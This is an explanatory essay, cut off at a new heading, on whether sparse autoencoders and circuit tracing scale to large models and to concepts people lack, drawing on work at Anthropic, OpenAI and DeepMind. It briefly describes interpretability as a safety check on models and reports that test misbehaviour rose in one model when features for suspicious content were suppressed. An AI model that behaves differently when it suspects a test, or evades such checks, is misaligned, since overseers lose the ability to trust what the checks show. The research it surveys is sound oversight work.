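# Whether interpretability scales to larger models and to superhuman concepts

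## What interpretability methods do, and two meanings of "scales"

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that predict how a text continues. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the predictions are good. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, the people who train a model can inspect every one of them and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare their position with that of a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will, but has yet to explain how the whole system behaves.

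Interpretability researchers have two main tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal state into simpler parts, and circuit analysis traces how those parts affect one another. Both gave their clearest early results on small networks, so people ask whether they scale. This can mean whether the tools can run on the largest models at a price somebody will pay, or whether they would still help people understand a model that reasoned with ideas no person has. Because of what the tools produce, a yes to one question doesn't settle the other.

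### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations hold what the model has computed about the text so far. A list of 512 numbers can also be treated as a point in a space of 512 dimensions, which is the more useful way to think about it.

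The obvious way to read activations is one position in the list at a time. Researchers call a position a neuron when the architecture gives it a special role. Some neurons stand for one thing, as researchers hoped, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

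Directions work better than positions for locating concepts in a model's activations. In older models that turn words into lists of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. They can't confirm this, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to define "feature" precisely in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but ended up with several working definitions and said they were not overly attached to the one they used.

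A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a model trained on much of the internet presumably needs more concepts than that. It can represent them using directions that are nearly perpendicular, since high-dimensional spaces have room for very many of these. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

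Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero most of the time, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. They called the implications for real models "very unclear", but Bricken and colleagues later found features in a real but tiny language model that no single neuron matched, as one would expect if superposition occurred there.

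### The sparse autoencoder

If features are in superposition, a researcher has to recover them from activations that mix them together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that does this by learning to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features drawn from a large set. The full set of features an SAE learns is called its dictionary.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. Let x be the activations for one token. The encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

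fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights that the SAE learns for feature i, the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, bᵢ is an adjustable constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

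F is the number of features and is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that multiplication, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, while a low λ gives a better reconstruction from features that are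 harder to interpret.

A case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Take academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, three of the things that the neuron above mixed together. For three features of equal importance and equal sparsity, Elhage and colleagues note that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, so let the directions be

d₁ (citations) = (1, 0)
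d₂ (HTTP requests) = (−0.5, 0.87)
d₃ (Korean text) = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is the first number in each pair. All three topics change its value, so on its own it is as ambiguous as the real neuron. Suppose the model reads a citation and the citation feature has strength 0.8. The activations are 0.8 × d₁ = (0.8, 0). Let the encoder's weights equal the three directions, with all constants at zero. The products are 0.8 for citations, −0.4 for HTTP requests and −0.4 for Korean text, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. This correctly leaves only citations, at 0.8, and the decoder rebuilds (0.8, 0) exactly.

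The penalty is needed because 0.8 of citations alone is not the only answer that fits. The three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so 1.2 of citations plus 0.4 of each of the other two also gives (0.8, 0). Both answers have the same reconstruction error, but the strengths sum to 0.8 in the first and 2.0 in the second. At λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.20, so training favours the answer with one active feature.

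The example also breaks down when several features are active at once. Suppose the input is a web request full of Korean, with both features at strength 1. The activations are d₂ + d₃ = (−1, 0). The encoder returns 0.5 for each feature, which identifies the right topics at half their strength, and the squared error is 0.25. If all three features are active at strength 1, they add up to (0, 0), the same activations as when none are active. So the scheme depends on overlaps being rare. With thousands of dimensions, a token can have many features active at once, but the scheme still depends on sparsity.

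The hand-worked example gives the encoder the three directions. The hard part for a real SAE is finding the directions without being told how many there are. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, like test error elsewhere in machine learning, but did not find a satisfactory one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using an SAE also means assuming that a model's concepts are directions and that few of them are active at a time. A concept that broke either assumption would come out in fragments or not at all.

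### From features to circuits

A dictionary lists the features a model may represent at some point in the network, but it doesn't show how the model uses them. A circuit shows how the model uses features to produce a particular behaviour. It consists of those features and the causal links between them.

A very small circuit computes the absolute value of a number. One neuron passes the number on if it is positive, a second passes on its negation if it is negative, and the next layer adds the two, so that |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In a better-known example, Chris Olah and colleagues found that an image classifier's car detector draws on earlier detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Nobody specified these parts in advance, and the network learned them because they helped it detect cars.

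In outline, a researcher builds a graph of SAE features by picking a behaviour and a prompt that brings it out, listing the features active at each layer, and estimating how much each earlier feature contributed to each later one. Where the path between two features is linear, the activations are a sum of terms fᵢdᵢ and the later feature multiplies that sum by its own encoder weights w, so feature i contributes fᵢ × (w · dᵢ). Real layers include nonlinear steps, so the researcher approximates the contributions, then checks them by setting an earlier feature to zero, running the model again, and seeing whether the later feature or the final answer changes. The researcher keeps only the links that matter, which gives a graph from the input to the output.

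Such a graph may match only the model's outputs, or it may match the intermediate steps as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the first behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is the relevant test for anyone who wants to know what a model is thinking, not just what it will output.

### Putting words to a feature

An SAE returns numbered directions without labels. In early work, people labelled a feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly and writing down what they had in common, which is impractical for a dictionary of a million features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Automated labelling of SAE features is based on their method. A language model describes what a feature responds to, and a language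 model then scores the description.

To describe a feature, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate it, with a separate bin for documents that don't activate it at all. It crops each sampled document to a short snippet around the token with the strongest activation, marks the tokens whose activation exceeds a tenth of the feature's maximum, and asks a language model for a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, the language model uses it to predict which bin each document in a set came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual bins.

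Other tests give the scorer a different guessing task. In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation token by token. In detection, it says whether a passage contains anything that would activate the feature, and in fuzzing, whether the marked words are the ones that do. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that this work cost about $50 for 540 features, most of it for scoring. That is roughly nine cents per feature, or about $93,000 for a million features at the same rate.

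SAE features do well by this kind of measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared them with single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, and the SAE features scored far higher. However, the measure is weaker than it looks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reanalyzed stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, where the pipeline had cropped most example texts so that the strongest token sat in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, where chance is 0.5. The language models that did read the labels reached 0.838. The stored runs omit the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code, and the rule's exact accuracy depends on that reconstruction. The labels still contained some information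 about the features. On text cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

A label can also accurately describe what triggers a feature but miss what the feature does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's neuron labels for both and found high error rates and little sign of the claimed causal role, even among the labels with the highest confidence. Those labels came from a 2023 model and were for neurons, which are harder to label than features.

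For superhuman concepts, the labeller's limits matter more than the procedure's error rate. The labeller is a language model trained on human text, and it can use perhaps 20 words. A high score shows that a short, familiar phrase can describe the feature. A low score is ambiguous, because the feature may be bad or may be a good one that no such phrase describes.

### Engineering scale and conceptual reach

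Engineering scale concerns whether a method can be run on a model of a given size at acceptable cost and quality. Most of the cost is computing time, which for an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Measures of quality include how much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces, how many features it needs per token, and what share of its features are live. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates over a sample of ten million tokens. Anthropic has trained SAEs on its Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI on GPT-4, so the dispute about engineering scale is over cost and quality.

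Conceptual reach is a method's ability to help people understand concepts and reasoning they do not already have, such as what a superhuman system is thinking. When Templeton and colleagues set out to scale their method, they asked whether practical engineering or some "more fundamental differences in how large models operate" might stop it. Both concerns are about whether the method would find good features in a large model, not whether a person could understand every feature it found.

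Suppose an SAE reconstructed the activations of the most capable existing model perfectly, with no dead features and effortless labelling. A reader could understand a feature for a familiar concept from its label. But if a feature represented a concept no person has thought of, the reader would get only an index number, passages that activate it, and a label naming the closest familiar topic. Measures of engineering quality would be the same in both cases.

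Conceptual reach can fail because a model's reasoning is too long to understand, as well as because its concepts are strange. A circuit might consist entirely of familiar concepts and still have ten thousand links, each clear on its own. It is doubtful that a person who checked every link would understand the whole argument. Long computer-generated proofs pose the same problem in mathematics.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar concept

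Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the set of concepts that a machine has and C_H for the set that its human interpreter has. The two share the concepts in C_M ∩ C_H. Machine concepts are those in C_M \ C_H, which the model uses and the interpreter does not currently have. If C_M were a subset of C_H, the interpreter could immediately understand everything the model's computations use. The definition of a machine concept is relative to one interpreter, so a model's concept from organic chemistry is a machine concept for most of us. For the question of superhuman systems, it makes more sense to let C_H cover the concepts people have collectively, so that a concept counts as human if some specialist could explain it.

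Three kinds of concept can then look equally foreign when they turn up in a dictionary.

Some are human concepts that are rare in text, such as the square antiprism. This is a solid with two square faces, one rotated an eighth of a turn relative to the other, joined by a band of eight triangles. Geometers and chemists know it, but most people have never heard of it. A model could have a feature for it that an SAE could easily miss, because leaving out a feature that almost never activates adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. Once someone finds the feature, though, one sentence is enough to explain it. The concept belongs to C_M ∩ C_H, and finding it is an engineering problem.

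Others are machine concepts that people could learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that effort, translation or a good explanation may help people understand such a concept, and they cite work on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts without ready names from the program's internals and used chosen positions to teach some of them to grandmasters, who then did better on positions they had not seen. When people learn a concept this way, it moves out of C_M \ C_H and into the overlap. Teaching it takes more than an SAE and a 20-word label, because somebody has to design the lessons and the learners have to study.

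The remaining kind is the alien concept, a machine concept that people cannot grasp even with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_A for the set of these, a subset of C_M \ C_H, and reserve the term "alien concept" for those that also matter to what the model computes. No example can be stated, because a description that conveyed the concept would show that people can learn it, and one that didn't would only point to it, as a feature's index number does.

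Indirect evidence is possible but weak. Researchers might find a feature that clearly drives a model's behaviour but for which every label fails. The same result could come from a poor dictionary that merged two concepts, a weak labeller, or a learnable concept that nobody had yet found the right way to teach. Observing that people have not understood a concept does not show that they never could. Claims about how large C_A is, or will become, therefore rest on general arguments about minds, worlds and training, not on confirmed examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that alien concepts are few or absent, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is also a conjecture, and they leave the arguments for and against it to later work.

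## The case that the remaining obstacle is engineering

People who think size and cost are the main obstacles to interpretability can point to its progress since October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published features from a one-layer language model. Seventeen months later, Anthropic was tracing chains of features through every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The argument holds even if the methods don't yet work well, as long as hardware, money and better training recipes have reduced each obstacle so far and the remaining ones are of the same kind.

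### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues wanted to study the simplest language model that they did not understand. Their model had one attention step, which moves information between tokens, and one MLP, a block of 512 neurons that processes each token separately. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features, but they did most of their close analysis on one with 4,096. They judged, subjectively, that more training data made the features sharper. Some features stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset them to respond to inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

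In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the network's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. On average fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. The main problem was dead features, which never activated. They made up roughly 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features, a little over four times as many as the middle one, despite being eight times its size.

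The Sonnet features are good evidence that large models do not work so differently from small ones that the method fails. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to insecure code, and when the researchers held it at five times its observed maximum, Sonnet wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security bug. The researchers chose features like these for their clear interpretations, so the examples show that good features exist in a large model, but not how good a typical one is.

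A few weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained at OpenAI on 40 billion tokens. The sparsity penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active, so Gao and colleagues dropped it and kept only the k strongest features for each token, setting the rest to zero. Without further changes, up to 90% of features died in their tests. They mostly fixed this by starting each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and adding a second training signal that pushed dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Only 7% of features in the 16-million dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice as large, though the two teams were working on different models.

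This is close to an ideal case for the engineering view, because an obstacle that seemed in May to block scaling at tens of millions of features seemed in June to come from a poor choice of starting weights.

### Scaling laws

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so a team with a fixed amount of compute has to trade a bigger dictionary against longer training. Templeton and colleagues trained many SAEs with different splits and recorded the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. The loss fell approximately as a power law, L ≈ a × C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are constants, so every doubling of compute removes about the same fraction of the loss. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with features growing somewhat faster.

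Such curves let a team find good settings with little compute. Templeton and colleagues extrapolated from smaller runs to choose the training length and learning rate for the 34-million-feature run, and the loss fell as predicted. Developers plan language model training in much the same way, which is part of why the engineering view seems natural to people who have watched those models grow.

Gao and colleagues fitted a more detailed law to their GPT-4 dictionaries, which gives the reconstruction error for n features with k active per token:

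L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the share of variance left unexplained, so an L of 1 is no better than always predicting the average activations. The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, but the second does not depend on n.

At k = 128, the first term is proportional to n^(−0.22). It is 0.10 with about 1 million features (2²⁰) and 0.05 with about 17 million (2²⁴). The second term is 0.18 in both cases, so a dictionary sixteen times larger lowers the unexplained share from about 28% to about 23%. The number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65 on GPT-4. Since compute is features times steps, the larger dictionary takes on the order of a hundred times as much to train.

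Gao and colleagues had not expected the constant second term, and suggested that activations may contain noise or structure other than sparse features. If the remainder is noise, there is nothing in it to find, but if it is structure that SAEs cannot represent, no amount of compute will let this method capture it, and the obstacle there would be scientific. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger model in the GPT-4 family needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and that its error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. The laws are regular enough to plan with, but they predict that further progress will take steadily more compute.

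### Storing and shuffling activations

Much of the work is moving data. To train an SAE, a team must run the model over billions of tokens and collect its activations. The team must also shuffle the activations, because those from neighbouring tokens come from the same document and resemble one another. Otherwise the SAE learns patterns that come only from their order.

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling data became a problem as datasets grew. Early datasets fit on one GPU, but by the time of the one-layer study the team had 100 terabytes. Its quick solution was to divide the shuffled output among many jobs, each of which had to read the entire dataset to find its share. This took hours at first and later days. In the replacement scheme, each job reads one slice of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, a hundred files.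 The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final order, the second files hold the next hundredth, and so on, so each hundredth can be shuffled separately. If a hundredth is still too large for memory, the team runs another pass. When each job can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes handle 10 terabytes and four handle 100 petabytes. The team says it stopped thinking about shuffling after that.

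Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, met the same kind of problem at Google DeepMind. Eight billion sets of activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, took up about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, so they stored them for reuse across SAEs. Disk speed then became the bottleneck, because an SAE is so small that it finishes each training step almost at once, and training a single one without delays required reading more than a gibibyte of data per second. So they built servers that read each dataset once and fed several training jobs together.

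These are standard problems in large-scale computing, and Anthropic describes the shuffle that way. In its post, the company predicted that engineering would be a major bottleneck to progress in interpretability. The post was also a recruitment notice for engineers, which is a reason to rely more on its examples than on its forecast.

### Dictionaries for every layer

The Sonnet and GPT-4 studies each looked at a single place in the model, but following a computation requires dictionaries throughout. Lieberum and colleagues trained them at three places in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, and at three layers of the 27-billion version. They trained more than 400 dictionaries, with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. They estimated that this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. Google DeepMind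 (2024) put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

Training one of these dictionaries takes little compute. With 131,000 features, one training step on 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. Training on eight billion tokens takes about two million such steps, or roughly a day.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and this time covered every layer of every size. It also adapted each SAE to the chat version of its model, using the model's own responses. Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the earlier amount, and more than a trillion trained parameters. Outside researchers can download all of it.

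### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the work from lists of features to the computation that connects them. It used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Like an SAE, a transcoder works through a few active features, but it can stand in for part of the model's computation. In the paper's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

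The researchers then replace all the model's MLP blocks with transcoder features. For one chosen prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes", so that the outputs match the real model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. This makes every remaining influence between features linear, so the researchers can calculate each link directly. The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. An algorithm prunes it to the nodes that matter most for the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

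In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and together these features favour the token "DAG". The researchers checked such graphs by suppressing features in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured influence across many pairs of features.

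The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers and left 21.7% of the activity unexplained, with 235 features active per token. On a small 18-layer research model, 10 million features left only 11.5% unexplained, with 88 active per token. Running entirely on transcoder features, with no corrections, the small model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. This result measures imitation rather than understanding. In a companion study of Haiku, attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts.

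A quarter is low for a tool that is supposed to explain a model, so the engineering view needs evidence that the figure will rise. The best evidence is that reconstruction and two automated measures of interpretability improved as the transcoder got larger. However, when the researchers nudged features in both the real model and its stand-in, the effects agreed well one layer later but diverged more with each further layer, and the errors in the sizes of the effects were greater in larger dictionaries. They suspected a technical cause in how the stand-in treats normalization, a step that rescales activations.

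Cost is a smaller obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. At $3 an hour, these would cost about $630 and $11,500. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing attribution graphs on open models, and people outside the large companies can now do this work.

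Anthropic also uses these tools to safety-test new models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, compared SAE features from early and late in training. Features for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in certain tests. In February 2026, Anthropic again reported using interpretability methods, this time to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 behaved as it did. A team with a release date will only use methods that run on the current model in reasonable time, so this is fair evidence that the engineering scales to current models.

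| Source | Model | Where in the model | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer research model | its only MLP block | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | middle layer | about 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one layer, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | three places in every layer | 16,000 to 131,000 per SAE, up to 1 million in a few layers |
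| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | all layers jointly | up to 30 million in total |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | every layer | 16,000 and 256,000 per SAE, up to 1 million in four layers |

Teams have gone wide in one layer or covered every layer more thinly. None of these runs does both.

### The cost of a full dictionary

The most obvious objection comes from Templeton and colleagues, who thought it quite likely that their 34 million features were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They called it untenable to get every feature in every layer with their method, because that would take much more compute than training Sonnet had taken.

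GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, so the two statements about Gemma Scope's compute imply about 4 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B. The 5-million-feature transcoder would need 6.9 × 10²¹, under 2% of that. However, it would have only about 120,000 features per layer, so this percentage doesn't show how much compute a full dictionary would need. If a full dictionary needs a hundred times more features than a team has now, and compute grows as n^1.65, training it would take about two thousand times as much compute. Gao and colleagues note that the exponent cannot hold forever, because each feature would end up with almost no examples to learn from, so very large dictionaries probably need more compute than the formula predicts.

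Training models that never develop superposition could remove the need for a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried this and abandoned it. They explain why with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the ambiguous neuron, even without superposition.

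The better reply is that algorithms have been improving quickly. Only a few hundred features out of millions are active on a token, and skipping the rest when rebuilding activations saves most of the arithmetic. McDougall and colleagues did this for dictionaries that span several layers, where the computation would otherwise grow with the square of the number of layers, and made it grow roughly in proportion to that number. Templeton and colleagues suggested dividing a dictionary among specialised parts so that each token uses only some of them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) continues this work by studying how to allocate sparsity across layers in transcoders. Labelling adds less than one might fear. At the nine cents per feature worked out earlier, labelling Sonnet's 12 million live features would cost about $1.1 million.

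A second reply is that an investigator needs only the features behind a particular behaviour, not the full dictionary. This is true of many uses, but it fails when those features are missing. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Almost every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Dictionaries cover unusual inputs least well, and those are often the inputs a safety investigator would most like to examine.

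### Features spread across layers

Training doesn't constrain which layer computes a feature, so a model may compute one partly in layer 17 and partly in layer 18. An SAE trained on either layer would capture only part of it. Templeton and colleagues called this cross-layer superposition and considered it a very fundamental problem. Training their SAEs on the residual stream helped somewhat, because the stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, but a feature that later layers finish computing would still look incomplete.

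Cross-layer transcoders address this because one feature can write to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with transcoders trained separately for each layer, using 10 million features in both cases. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the single-layer version. On one prompt, the single-layer version produced a chain of seven steps made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version gathered into features at the first layer. With equal training compute, the cross-layer version did as well or better, depending on the measure.

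In the same example, however, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through the layers. If the real model works that way, the cross-layer graph leaves out this reinforcement and makes the mechanism look simpler than it is. Cross-layer transcoders are also harder to engineer for larger models. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and for the others they trained dictionaries covering four selected layers.

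Attention is the larger gap. Because the method freezes attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model attended to particular tokens. When Haiku is given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answers B because a feature marks B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made the graphs essentially useless, and they expect that new methods are needed. I think this problem needs more research, not just a larger budget.

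### Optimising without a ground truth

The one-layer study had no ground truth to check a dictionary against and no satisfactory measure of quality, and the larger studies had the same problem. Templeton and colleagues could not say how to weigh reconstruction error against sparsity in the loss, and Lieberum and colleagues found no consensus on a reliable measure. Reconstruction and sparsity can both be perfect in a useless dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features and one active per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate feature for every point in the space, which would teach us nothing.

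Defenders of the engineering view reply that measures of dictionary quality mostly improve together. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with lower loss tended to have more interpretable features. Gao and colleagues' tests included whether some feature matched each of 61 known distinctions, such as sentiment or language, and whether removing a feature had a narrow effect on the output. The scores generally rose with dictionary size, although they broke down when too many features were active at once.

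A stricter test is to substitute the reconstruction into the model and measure how well it still predicts text, since this does not depend on anyone's idea of a good feature. The result is usually reported by comparing the damage with that from deleting the activations altogether. On that scale, the 16-million dictionary for GPT-4 scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues thought this measure too generous, because deleting the activations is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. They instead asked how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts only as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, and found that it would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The second number is more informative for anyone who wants to understand what makes a large model better than a smaller one.

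Engineers can make progress without a ground truth, but they can't easily tell how much. McDougall and colleagues moved partway towards a better target by briefly retraining some of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

### DeepMind's negative results

The most influential objection came from people who had built the tools. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including several of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, reported a test of SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt unlike those in the training examples. The team compared classifiers built from SAE features with a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE classifiers did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar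 ones. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs. In December 2025 it set out a "pragmatic" approach, which starts from concrete problems in AI safety, measures progress on test tasks and treats a near-complete account of a model's workings as a less promising goal. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, also list poor results on classification and steering among the known limitations of SAEs.

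When the DeepMind team trained SAEs on chat data, the gap between the SAEs and the probe closed by about half, so some of the failure was an engineering problem caused by training on the wrong text. Members of the same team then included chat-adapted SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. Nobody has shown that a larger dictionary or better data would close the other half of the gap.

The rest of the reply is that the test favored the probe. Building a probe requires someone who already has the concept and can label examples of it, while training an SAE does not. Templeton and colleagues had earlier built probes for several concepts from only a handful of examples. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer Sonnet as intended, even where the SAE feature worked. Nobody can label examples of a superhuman concept that nobody has, so an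 SAE could be more useful there even if probes did better on every familiar concept. But the DeepMind result does weaken the reason for trusting SAEs with such concepts, because people could check the dictionary against a concept they knew, harmful intent, and it matched that concept less well than a simple probe did.

### What is settled about engineering scale

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to commercial models, including GPT-4 in 2024. No published run has reached a size at which the features stopped making sense. Training dictionaries for every layer of a mid-sized model costs a fraction of what it cost to train the model, and an outside group can afford to train a useful dictionary. Doubts in 2023 that the method would scale from 512 neurons to a production system were wrong.

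Templeton and colleagues, however, had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains and no way of telling when they had found them all. The best evidence on the trend, from the GPT-4 family, is that a dictionary of fixed size explains less of a larger model. As developers make larger models, dictionaries have to grow to keep the same coverage. Better algorithms may well overcome this problem, as they did with dead features, but the published scaling laws do not show that they will.

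If a model uses concepts that people lack, some of them may already be among the live features, where finding them takes no more computing but recognising them is difficult. Others may be in the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activity that the dictionary leaves unexplained, and only better dictionaries can reveal those. Engineering progress helps interpretability reach superhuman concepts to the extent that it reveals what is in this error.

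## How results on model size are read as results on superhuman models

Better dictionaries help with superhuman concepts only if they uncover some, but people easily take a success on a larger model as evidence that interpretability will work on superhuman models. "Scales" can refer to size or intelligence, and the largest models have usually been the most capable, so the two are easy to confuse. The best-known statements from Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly narrower than they sound, though one moves from size to intelligence without an argument.

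### Statements about size

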